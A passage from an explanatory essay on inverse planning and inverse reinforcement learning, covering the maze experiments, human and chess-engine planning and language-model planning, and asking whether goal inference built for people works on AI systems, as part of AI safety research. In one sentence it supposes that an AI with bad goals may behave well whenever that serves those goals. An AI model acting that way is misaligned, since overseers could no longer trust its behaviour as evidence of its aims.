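# Can models that infer human goals from behaviour be applied to AI systems that plan differently?

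## What is inverse planning, and why might it fail on AI systems?

Inverse planning is a method for inferring an agent's goal from its actions. An agent is anything that chooses what to do, such as a person, a chess engine or a language model that operates a computer. The observer assumes a model of how agents plan, works out what an agent with each candidate goal would probably do, and favours the goals that make the observed actions likely. Cognitive scientists use the method to explain how people understand one another. Computer scientists use a close relative, inverse reinforcement learning, to infer preferences from records of behaviour such as car journeys.

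The same methods might also reveal the goals of AI systems. Knowing what a system is trying to achieve would make it easier to predict its behaviour in untested situations, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats that kind of prediction as a core problem of AI safety. But Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the field has no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to such systems. The methods built for people assume that an agent plans in a particular way, where planning means choosing an action by working out where possible courses of action would lead. AI systems may not plan that way.

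### Goals, policies and planning models

Suppose a woman leaves her house each morning and comes to a fork in the road. The street on the left leads to a cafe and the street on the right to a library. Her goal is the state she is trying to bring about, such as being at the cafe. Her policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action she could take in every situation she might be in. A neighbour watching from a window sees her actions, which are samples from her policy, but never sees her goal.

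To infer the woman's destination from her left turn, the neighbour needs a planning model, an assumption about how an agent turns its goals and beliefs into actions. The natural assumption is that she knows the streets and takes the short way to wherever she is going, in which case the turn points to the cafe. But if she is new in town and has mixed up the two streets, the same turn points to the library, and the neighbour can't tell from the turn alone which case applies.

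People seem to assume from a very early age that others pursue their goals efficiently. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reviews experiments in which infants between six and twelve months old expected an actor to reach the same goal by the most efficient route even after the surroundings had changed. The infants expected the same of two-dimensional shapes moving on a screen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the underlying idea, that agents tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently given what they believe, the principle of rationality. Inverse planning uses this principle to infer an agent's goals from its actions.

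### The formula and the choice rule

The backward step is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the probability of a goal given the observed actions. P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave that goal before seeing the actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would take those actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to one. In the full formula, every term also depends on the environment, because a detour is informative only if the observer knows a shorter route was available.

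The planning model enters through the likelihood. Most researchers fill it in with the Boltzmann choice rule, also called the softmax rule, under which an agent picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The value of an action measures how well things will go for an agent with that goal if it takes the action and continues from there. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that the agent chooses at random when β = 0 and gets closer to always taking the best action as β grows towards infinity.

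Suppose turning left at the fork has value +1 for someone heading to the cafe and −1 for someone heading to the library, and turning right has the opposite values. With β = 1, someone heading to the cafe turns left with probability e / (e + 1/e), or 0.88, and someone heading to the library turns left with probability 0.12. If the neighbour starts with even odds, one left turn raises the probability of the cafe to 0.88. A second left turn, at another fork with the same values, also multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and raises the probability to 0.98.

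| β | Cafe after one left turn | Cafe after two left turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |

The prior matters too. If only one walker in ten goes to the cafe, a single left turn at β = 1 raises the probability that the walker is going there to 0.45, so the library is still the better guess. Two left turns raise it to 0.86.

*Human irrationality* (2021) calls the Boltzmann rule the most popular model of noisy choice in work on inferring rewards, and *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces it to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. In one common interpretation, the agent makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often than minor ones. Economists interpret the same formula differently. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both traditions,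 Rawat and Rust (2026) show that it also describes an agent who always chooses the best action but responds to some factors that the observer cannot see, so the choices look random only to the observer.

Under either reading, the rule leaves out much of what planning involves. As *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* points out, the probability of an action depends on its true value, not on how much effort an agent would need to discover that value. Under the rule, a chess move that forces a win in twelve moves is a good move, and an agent that cannot see that far ahead looks merely noisy. The rule's predictions also depend on how the observer counts the options, so it can mispredict people as well as machines. *LESS is More* (2020) gives a case much like the fork. With one route to the left and one equally good route to the right, the rule predicts that half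 of all walkers go left. If the right-hand way is split into three routes of the same quality, the prediction for the left drops to a quarter, although nothing about the left-hand way has changed.

### The maze experiments

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people's judgements about goals follow the formula. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze on a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. Letters marked three possible goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. In each of 99 scenes, the animation paused partway and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The cover story described the dots as members of an intelligent alien species, filmed by scientists.

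The second experiment also had 16 participants, who saw a longer path and were then asked what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

The researchers compared these ratings with four models. In all four, the agent incurred a small penalty for every step and chose its moves by the Boltzmann rule, but the models differed in the goals they allowed. In the first, the agent had a single fixed goal. In the second, the goal could change along the way, and in the third, the agent could pass through a subgoal before the final goal. The fourth was a simple heuristic that used only the latest move and treated whatever the dot had just moved towards as the goal. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' ratings, where 1 is perfect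 agreement.

| Assumption about the goal | Judging during the path | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model in each experiment fits very closely. In the first experiment, the heuristic fits almost as well (0.96 against 0.97), because on most paths the latest move and the whole path point to the same goal. The evidence that people do something more elaborate comes from a small group of scenes with a gap in the wall. When the dot went round the wall and its latest steps fitted goals A and B equally, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. A dot heading for B would have gone through the gap, but the heuristic cannot take account of a route the dot did not take, so it gave the two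 goals about equal ratings.

These experiments measure how people interpret agents' behaviour, not whether those interpretations are correct. The experimenters drew each alien's path themselves, by picking a destination and a way round or through the wall. They also chose β to make the model agree with the participants, so it describes the participants' judgements rather than how the aliens plan. In the second experiment, the instructions said that the scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go, and the best-fitting β for the changing-goal model fell from 2.0 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that the wording may have led participants to expect noisier agents, though the task was also harder. The model could reach the same 0.97 correlation with participants' judgements if real aliens chose their routes on some quite different principle and every participant had misread them.

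Baker and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether people's intuitive model matches how humans actually produce actions. They think the match may be good for walking through a two-dimensional space, which humans have long practised, but they allow that the intuitive model may be simpler than the truth elsewhere, as people's intuitive physics is. Their samples were small and came from one university's volunteer pool. All four models shared one planning model, so the comparison is mainly evidence about which goals people attribute, and provides little evidence about whether another planning model would have fitted equally well.

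*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) kept the earlier design but extended the model to include beliefs that can be false. In the central example, a student walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and returns to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food, which is nowhere in the scene, and had hoped to find it round the corner. Across 73 such scenes, the model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with observers' ratings of the student's desires and at 0.78 with their ratings of his beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were correlated at 0.72 with their ratings of desires and not at all with their ratings of beliefs. Here too, the researchers fitted β to the observers' judgements. The framework is still in use,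 and *AutoToM* (2025) automatically chooses which mental states to include for a given question.

### Inferring rewards

Inverse planning usually works with a short list of candidate goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function, which is more detailed because it assigns a number to each outcome or state. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. This is the reverse of reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a reward function and learns by trial and error to behave in a way that earns a high total reward.

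*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), set out the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. The difficulty is that any given policy is optimal under many different reward functions. If every outcome has reward zero, for example, no action is better than any other, so all behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore favoured reward functions that distinguish the observed policy from the alternatives. Later researchers added probabilities, often through the Boltzmann rule, which made inverse reinforcement learning nearly the same as inverse planning. Rawat and Rust treat the 2009 maze work as a parallel line of the same research.

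The method can predict human choices on a very large scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers care about in a route, such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. AI safety researchers also first applied the method to people. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on what happens when the assumed model of the agent is wrong, describe the hope that machines could learn human values by watching human behaviour. Inferring the goals of an AI system reverses these roles, with a person observing the machine.

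### The objection

The case against using human-based models in this way has a simple form:

1. AI systems plan differently from people.
2. The goal that an observer infers depends on the observer's planning model.
3. So an observer who applies a planning model built for people to an AI system will infer the wrong goal.

Both premises are plausible. Neither is enough as it stands, and the conclusion needs more than the two of them together.

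A difference in planning matters only if it changes what the system does, because only P(actions | goal) enters the formula. If a chess engine compares millions of positions and a grandmaster recalls a familiar pattern, but both would play the same moves for the same goals, an observer can use one planning model for both. The system must also depart from the observer's model, not just from how people plan. The standard models describe a nearly ideal planner with some noise added, and people fall short of that, so a very strong engine could fit a "human" planning model better than a human does. Rawat and Rust argue that people cannot be perfect optimisers because AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, beats every human player. They add that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited reasoning ability.

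Language models seem to be a harder case. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) finds that language models look fewer moves ahead than people do in the same game. Arghal and colleagues say that behaviour can in principle reveal an agent's goal if the agent sees its whole situation, maximises its utility and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the observer can design environments to test it in. They judge these strong assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

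Arghal and colleagues ran an experiment much like the alien mazes. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, to walk to a goal square on a grid. In one version the grid also held a key, which was useless because there was no door. The agent picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards it. An observer using the subgoal model from the maze experiments might conclude that the agent wanted the key. Arghal and colleagues treat the key as a distraction, and its effect was small overall, since about 97 per cent of all moves were optimal. But we cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the agent moved towards the key because of a flaw in its planning or because reaching the key was a minor goal of its own.

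It is mathematically certain that the inferred goal depends on the planning model. Steinhardt and Evans give an everyday case. Someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, and an observer who assumes that the person knew this will infer that they like walking. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) states the general worry: if the Boltzmann rule cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. The objection requires the dependence to be strong, but at the fork some errors in the planning model do little harm. Suppose the neighbour assumes β = 1 and the walker's true β is 3. After one left turn, the neighbour gives the cafe a probability of 0.88 instead of the correct 0.998. The neighbour is too cautious but still names the right goal. With even prior odds, any positive β makes the cafe the more likely goal.

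So the argument needs two more claims to be valid. The first is that AI planning differs from the model in a way that changes which goal seems most likely, or at least misleads the observer about how confident to be. Misspecification is researchers' term for any mismatch between the observer's planning model and how the agent actually chooses, and its effect on the inference depends on its size and kind. The second claim is that the observer cannot correct the model. But an observer who can watch an AI system work on tasks with known goals may be able to learn how it plans, and then use that knowledge on tasks where the goal is unknown.

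Some failures of inverse planning would also be wrongly blamed on differences in planning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* argues that even if an agent is competent and optimal, its past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new environment, because the observer does not know the agent's model of the world. Arghal and colleagues raise two more difficulties that could arise even with an agent that planned exactly as people do. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, and an observer can mistake this for a lack of interest. A system with bad goals may also behave well whenever good behaviour serves those goals.

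### Three degrees of transfer

An observer that uses a human-based model may need small or large changes before the model works on an AI system. Transfer, the model's success on an AI system, is therefore a matter of three degrees rather than a simple yes or no. A delivery robot at the same fork illustrates them.

- Unchanged transfer: the model works with the parameters that suit people. The robot makes the correct turn for its destination 88 times in 100, just as the rule with β = 1 predicts for a person.
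- Transfer after refitting: the equations stay and their parameters change. The robot turns correctly 98 times in 100, so the observer raises β to 2 and then reads its goals properly.
- Transfer after replacement: no setting of the parameters will do, and the observer needs another planning model. Suppose the robot judges each street only by the direction in which it sets off, and the street to the cafe starts out towards the library before it bends round. Bound for the cafe, the robot turns right, and every positive β leads the observer to the wrong goal. A myopic model, which judges each action by its immediate result and ignores later ones, gets the goal right.

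Replacement is a much weaker success than the other two. Bayes' rule applies to any agent whose actions depend on its goal, so the method of inference carries over from the study of people, but none of the psychology does. The objection would then hold for human planning models but not for inverse planning itself.

In all three degrees, success means finding the right goal, and a model can predict actions well without doing so. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to get a reward on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time.

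## How do people plan, and how do chess engines plan?

Board games let researchers study planning separately from goals. Players normally want to win and can see the whole position, so when two players choose different moves in the same position, it is usually because they plan differently. Psychologists have used these games to build models of human planning that predict single moves, and engineers have used them to build programs that beat every human player. Comparing these models with these programs shows which differences in planning affect the moves, and only those differences could mislead an observer who infers goals from moves.

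### How people limit their planning

Researchers usually picture planning as a search tree, the branching set of future actions and replies that an agent considers. An agent with K options at each of N steps faces K^N possible sequences. If every chess position offered 30 legal moves, there would be 810,000 sequences to consider when looking four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and 729 million when looking six plies ahead. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews how people avoid considering most of these sequences.

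People prune the tree, which means they drop a branch without following it to its end. In one experiment, participants moved through a network of states and gained or lost points at each step. The best route included large losses that made later gains possible. Participants considered several branches but abandoned the unpromising ones, which makes it easy to miss a route that starts badly.

People also rely on habit. The standard test is a game with two successive choices. Each option in the first choice usually leads to its own pair of further options but occasionally to the other pair, and the second choice may win money. Suppose a player's first choice leads to the less likely pair and the player wins. A player acting from habit repeats the first choice because a win followed it, while a player who plans switches because the other first option is more likely to lead to the winning pair.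 Real players show a mixture of the two patterns. But Kuperwajs and colleagues warn that a sophisticated form of habit learning can look like planning, and that planning with mistaken beliefs about the game can look like habit.

A person can also combine the two by searching a few steps ahead and then using a remembered value instead of searching further. This reduces search depth, the number of steps an agent looks ahead. In a task where participants traced a path through a scrolling field of disks, they preferred looking fewer steps ahead to calculating less precisely.

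All these shortcuts save time and effort, and people seem to judge sensibly when more thought is worthwhile. Researchers analysed 12.5 million online chess games with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, to estimate how much a player would gain in each position by searching deeply instead of shallowly. Players thought for longer where the gain was larger, and this effect was greater in stronger players. The Boltzmann choice rule with a fixed β cannot represent a player who is careful in one position and hasty in the next.

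### A model of practised players

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these ideas in a model of how people play one game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so players have to think ahead.

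The model chooses a move in five steps:

1. It randomly ignores some of the patterns on the board for the whole of that move. This represents a lapse of attention.
2. It gives a position a heuristic value, a quick estimate of how good the position is, made without looking further ahead. It counts patterns such as two or three pieces in a row, multiplies each count by a weight and subtracts the opponent's total. It also adds some random noise.
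3. It estimates the position after each legal move and prunes every move that falls too far below the best one.
4. It follows the most promising line and adds the opponent's replies. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, and revises the value of the original move to match. If another line now looks better, it switches to that one. Computer scientists call this best-first search.
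5. After each round of step 4, it stops with a fixed probability and plays the move with the highest value.

The model prunes moves before checking whether any of them wins, so a lapse of attention can make it discard a winning move, a blunder people also make. On rare occasions, the model skips all five steps and moves at random.

The researchers fitted the model's ten parameters separately to each of 40 people who played one another. The model predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves left out of the fitting, far more than chance. They also compared it with 22 alternatives, and found that predictions got worse if they removed the heuristic, the lapses of attention or the search tree. The version without a tree is myopic, so its poorer fit is evidence that practised players look ahead. In another test, 30 people who knew the game watched short stretches of play and judged whether humans or the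 model had produced them. They were right only 55.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Moves alone are weak evidence about a hidden process, so van Opheusden and colleagues also checked the model against data they had not used to fit it. The search trees it built predicted how long people took over each move, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate group of ten players, the squares the model visited in its search correlated at 0.54 with the squares the players looked at. These moderate correlations suggest that people build something like the model's tree, but much of the detail remains uncertain.

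The researchers also used the model to study how practice changes play. Thirty people played five sessions, and their estimated search depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on results, rose by about 90 points. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players' heuristic did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth also rose and lapses fell, but the heuristic improved too, perhaps because these users started with a worse one.

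When the researchers set time limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, players searched more deeply with more time but played no better. According to the model, they overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper search.

The estimated depth for most players was four to six plies, more than players reported and more than earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the model plans the later plies only loosely and often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When they added a rule that stops the search once the choice is unlikely to change, the estimates fell, although depth still rose with practice. Depth estimates can therefore be compared only if they come from the same model, which matters when estimating the depth of language models that have played this game.

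### How people plan in a new game

People plan much less when a game is new to them. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, created 121 board games by varying the rules of noughts and crosses, such as board size and the number of pieces needed in a row. Their model of a newcomer looks one ply ahead. It scores each move by how far the move advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's, then picks one by the Boltzmann rule. To judge whether a game is fair, the model simulates about six complete games played this way and counts the results.

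The researchers compared the shallow model with a deeper one, similar to the model for four-in-a-row, that searches about five plies ahead. When 238 people judged the fairness of the games before playing any of them, the shallow model explained 81 per cent of the variation in their average judgements and the deeper model 65 per cent. Given how much people disagreed, no model could have explained more than about 82 per cent. The deeper model examined about 500 times as many positions as the shallow one.

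Another 302 people then played some of the games once each. Across 9,892 moves, the shallow model assigned people's actual moves about 1.7 times as much probability, on a geometric average, as the deeper model did. It described play best in 37 of 41 games. The exceptions included ordinary noughts and crosses, which everyone already knew, and some games in which a player loses by getting the pieces in a row. Deeper models did about as well as the shallow one near the end of a game, when fewer moves remain to consider.

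Another 314 people watched videos of these games and estimated where the player would or should go next. They were in almost the same position as the observer in inverse planning, except that they already knew the goal. Their estimates were closest to the shallow model's predictions. The deeper model's predictions were further from their estimates than those of a model that moved at random, because the deeper model often put most of its probability on strong moves that beginners would not think of. So people don't seem to assume perfect planning when they watch a beginner.

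A model of human planning therefore needs different settings for different players. Collins and colleagues treat the newcomer's model as a reduced version of the expert's, with a shallower search and a simpler heuristic. Moving from a newcomer to a practised player thus means refitting the model rather than replacing it.

### How chess engines search

*Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes two leading chess engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, which search in different ways. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will choose its best move. It keeps track of the best result it can already guarantee, and stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that would lead to a worse one. The opponent could always choose that reply, so checking the others can't make the move any better. This saves a great deal of work without changing which move Stockfish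 chooses.

Stockfish also takes shortcuts that can temporarily change the answer. It skips some lines that look hopeless and searches less deeply into others that seem likely to be poor. It repeats the search at increasing depth, so it corrects these mistakes if it has enough time. A small neural network supplies the heuristic value at the end of each line.

Leela is an open-source project that set out to reproduce AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess. Both use Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a much larger neural network. For any position, the network gives a probability to each legal move and estimates who is winning. The search then runs many simulations. Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position, and at each step it takes the move with the highest score:

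score = average result so far + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the probability that the network gives to the move, and c sets how much the search explores. At first, the search favours the moves that the network rates as most probable. The second part of the formula shrinks as a move collects visits, so the results matter more over time, and the search gradually tries moves it has visited less. At the end, the engine plays the move with the most visits. AlphaZero trained its network on games against itself to predict both the final result and how the search would distribute its visits, so the network learns to predict immediately what a search would find.

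In the final of a computer chess tournament in March 2021, Stockfish examined an average of about 150 million positions per second and Leela about 140,000. At those rates, Stockfish would examine about 1.5 billion positions in ten seconds and Leela about 1.4 million, both far more than a person could consider. But Leela's search is more like a person's than Stockfish's is, because it uses quick judgement to choose which positions to examine.

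Maharaj and colleagues tested Stockfish and Leela on a chess problem that several grandmasters had failed to solve at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, but which the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved. The solution sacrifices a knight and, in a corrected version of the problem, forces checkmate within 30 plies. Stockfish found it after examining about 1.9 billion positions. Leela examined 60 million without finding it, and spent 92.5 per cent of them on a tempting capture. When the researchers played the first move for the engines, Leela found the checkmate after examining 5.5 million positions and Stockfish after about 500 million. The researchers suggest that Tal may have pictured the final checkmate first and then looked for a way to reach it, which neither engine does.

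### One tree, four ways of searching it

An invented example shows how these methods can lead to different moves. A player has three possible moves, and the opponent has three replies to each. The numbers show how good each position is for the player.

| First move | Heuristic value | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop a piece | +3 | +1 | +2 | +4 |
| B: take a pawn | +2 | −2 | +4 | +5 |
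| C: give up a knight | −3 | +6 | +7 | +9 |

The opponent will choose the reply with the lowest number, so A is worth +1, B is worth −2 and C is worth +6. C, the sacrifice, is the best move, although it looks the worst at first.

**Alpha-beta search** examines all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees +1. The first reply to B gives −2, so B cannot be better than A and the engine skips the other two replies. It then examines all three replies to C and plays C. In total, it examines seven of the nine final positions.

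**Monte Carlo tree search** depends on the network. Suppose the network gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, treats the replies as equally likely, and estimates each position at a tenth of its value in the table. With c = 1.25, the first six simulations cover A and all its replies, B and one reply, and nothing after C. If the engine had to move now, it would play A. When the search first tries C, it gets an estimate of −0.3 and goes back to other moves. Under the formula, it cannot return to C until at least 41 simulations have passed. The second visit reaches a position with an estimate of +0.6, and C becomes the most visited move after enough further simulations.

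**A practised person**, according to the four-in-a-row model, starts with the heuristic values. If they prune every move more than 4 points below the best, they drop C immediately. They then examine the replies to A, which falls to +1, and to B, which falls to −2, so they return to A and play it. A person who overlooked the reply worth −2 through inattention would still think B was worth +4 and play that instead.

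According to the model for new games, **a newcomer** compares only the heuristic values. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives A a probability of 73 per cent, B 27 per cent and C 0.2 per cent.

| Player | Final positions examined | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta search | 7 of 9 | C |
| Monte Carlo tree search, six simulations | 4 of 9 | A |
| Monte Carlo tree search, many simulations | All 9 | C |
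| Practised person | 6 of 9, none after C | A |
| Newcomer | None | Usually A |

All four are trying to win, but an observer with the wrong planning model could conclude otherwise. Suppose the observer initially thinks a player is equally likely to be trying to win or lose, and uses the newcomer's model. If an engine plays C, the observer will favour "trying to lose" by more than 500 to 1. An observer can make the opposite mistake by assuming that the player has examined every reply. If this observer applies the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 to the true values and sees a person play A, they will favour "trying to lose" by about 7 to 1.

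The example is deliberately extreme. In most real positions, the move that looks good at first still looks good after a search, and Maharaj and colleagues note that Leela's quick judgement usually makes up for its smaller search. An observer would also see a whole game, not one move. But sacrifices show that a difference in search alone can reverse the inferred goal, even when the observer knows the rules and sees the whole board.

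### Does a network look ahead without a search?

Leela's network can also play without building a search tree, by producing a probability for each move in a single pass. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site. It might do this by recognising patterns, or it might have learned to look ahead internally.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) gave the first evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker network did not. Each solution included at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

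The researchers first looked for the parts of the network that affected its choice. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the changed position into its calculation for the original position. Copying the activity for the square where the third ply would land had an unusually large effect. In one layer, it was enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Copying the activity for any unrelated square would have reduced it to no lower than about 37 per cent. The network's current choice thus depended on information stored at the square of a future move.

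The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third ply to the square of the first. They then trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict the best move two turns later from Leela's internal activity, and it was right 92 per cent of the time. A probe trained on a network with random weights reached only 15 per cent, so the information came from what Leela had learned and not from the probe itself.

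These results come only from difficult puzzles that Leela had solved. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues tested only whether the network looks ahead along one line of play, and did not test whether it compares several.

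Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer lines and found information in the network about moves up to seven plies ahead. The signal was weak at the seventh ply, the player's own fourth move. Cruz examined 609 positions in which the network was split between two good moves. Disrupting information about the later part of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other move, which suggests that it weighs alternatives. But the effects varied greatly with the pattern of captures, and some components mattered mainly when checkmate was near. Cruz therefore cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

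*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a chess network's learned expectations can override its look-ahead when it chooses a move. If so, finding a planning process inside a network does not show that its moves follow from that process. Anyone inferring goals from the network's behaviour would still need to test the planning model against its moves.

This network's training also blurs the line between recognition and search. An earlier version of Leela searched many positions, and the newer network learned to copy the results. Human experts may do something similar when they immediately recognise a move they once had to work out, although nobody has shown that the two processes are alike.

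### Strength, moves and algorithms

Engines differ from people in how well they play, which moves they choose and how they choose them. One of these differences does not imply another. Stockfish and Leela both play far better than any person, but they search in different ways. A weaker engine may also make different mistakes from a weaker person.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a network trained on human games to imitate people's choices, and reported that it matched human moves much more often than existing engines did. The original Maia used separate versions to imitate players at different levels. *Maia-2* (2024) combined the levels in one network and compared its predictions with those of Stockfish, Leela and the original Maia.

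Maia-2 predicts 53.25 per cent of human moves, averaged across skill levels, according to its developers' figure, quoted in *Otter* (2026). Otter, a newer network, predicts 55.23 per cent, but its developers did not run both networks on the same games, so the two-point lead is uncertain. It is more informative to compare the full version of Otter with one that is given only the position, without the clock or the earlier moves of the game, and predicts 47.61 per cent. The difference fits the evidence that people adjust their thinking to the time they have. *Matilda* (2026) names a third generation, Maia-3, as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3 and adopted a shared test set of 884,049 positions, which makes comparisons easier.

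A score of about 55 per cent is better than it sounds. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position, so no model could approach 100 per cent for amateurs. The score also depends on which moves are counted. *UniMaia* (2026) explains that tests commonly leave out the first ten plies and moves made in a severe time scramble. Agreement on single moves is only one measure of how similar two players are.

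Maia predicts human moves without describing how people produce them. It learns directly from games which moves people play in which positions, and Kuperwajs and colleagues say that there is still no step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess. A planning model can therefore predict moves correctly using a different algorithm from the one people use, and this may be good enough for inferring goals.

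People can narrow the gap between their moves and an engine's by learning from the engine. In *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters using example positions. The grandmasters then did better on positions that used those concepts. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar moves rest on ideas that people can learn without copying its search.

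Maia has a more serious limitation for inverse planning. It learned from people who were nearly all trying to win, so it estimates the probability of each move only for that goal. To infer whether a player is trying to win, draw or lose, an observer also needs the probabilities for the other two goals. A search model can supply them, because the observer can change what counts as a good result and run the search again. Collins and colleagues did something similar when they used one planning model for 121 games with different rules for winning. Their model worked well for most games but fitted people poorly in some where completing a row loses. Even for people, a planning model that works for one goal may fail when the goal is reversed.

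## How do language models plan?

Unlike a chess engine, which searches by a procedure that its designers wrote, a language model has no hand-written planning procedure. It is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It produces its output one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network's fixed number of layers. Planning could happen inside those passes, in text that the model writes before it answers, or in a separate program that calls the model many times. To infer a system's goals, an observer needs a model of how planning works in whichever of these decides the system's actions.

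### Inside the network, on the page or in outside software

A model might settle on a later word before it writes the earlier ones. Researchers can detect this kind of planning only by examining the network's internal activity, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela's chess network.

A language model can plan in its reasoning trace, the text it writes before giving an answer or taking an action. Each token of the trace becomes part of the input used to predict the next token, so the model can write down an intermediate result and continue from it. Developers now train models to write traces of thousands of tokens, which often explore the consequences of different actions.

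Software outside the model can do much of the organising. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, trained a small language model from scratch to carry out single steps of a planning procedure. A surrounding program kept the steps in an external memory and showed the model one block of it at a time. The model returned any actions to take, new instructions to store and the address of the block to read next. This system solved more than 99 per cent of problems in two puzzles, restacking blocks and sorting a pile of pancakes by flipping the top part of it. A variant solved the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, with up to 20 disks. With 20 disks the puzzle takes more than a million moves, but no single call to the model had to look far ahead. Because the researchers chose the procedure and trained the model on it, the result shows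 that a language model can carry out a planning procedure reliably, but not that it would plan this way on its own.

### Search trees in reasoning traces

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, by Sixing Chen and colleagues, offers the closest comparison with people. It tested language models on four-in-a-row, the game that van Opheusden and colleagues had studied. The models' training data probably contains much less about this game than about chess, so they are less able to play from memory. Each model received the rules and a line of text describing the board, and could reason before giving its move. The 27 models played a tournament of 1,404 games, four between each pair.

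Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, provide only a summary of their reasoning. The rest of the study therefore covers the 14 models with readable traces, such as DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. These 14 models produced 9,696 traces in 1,092 games.

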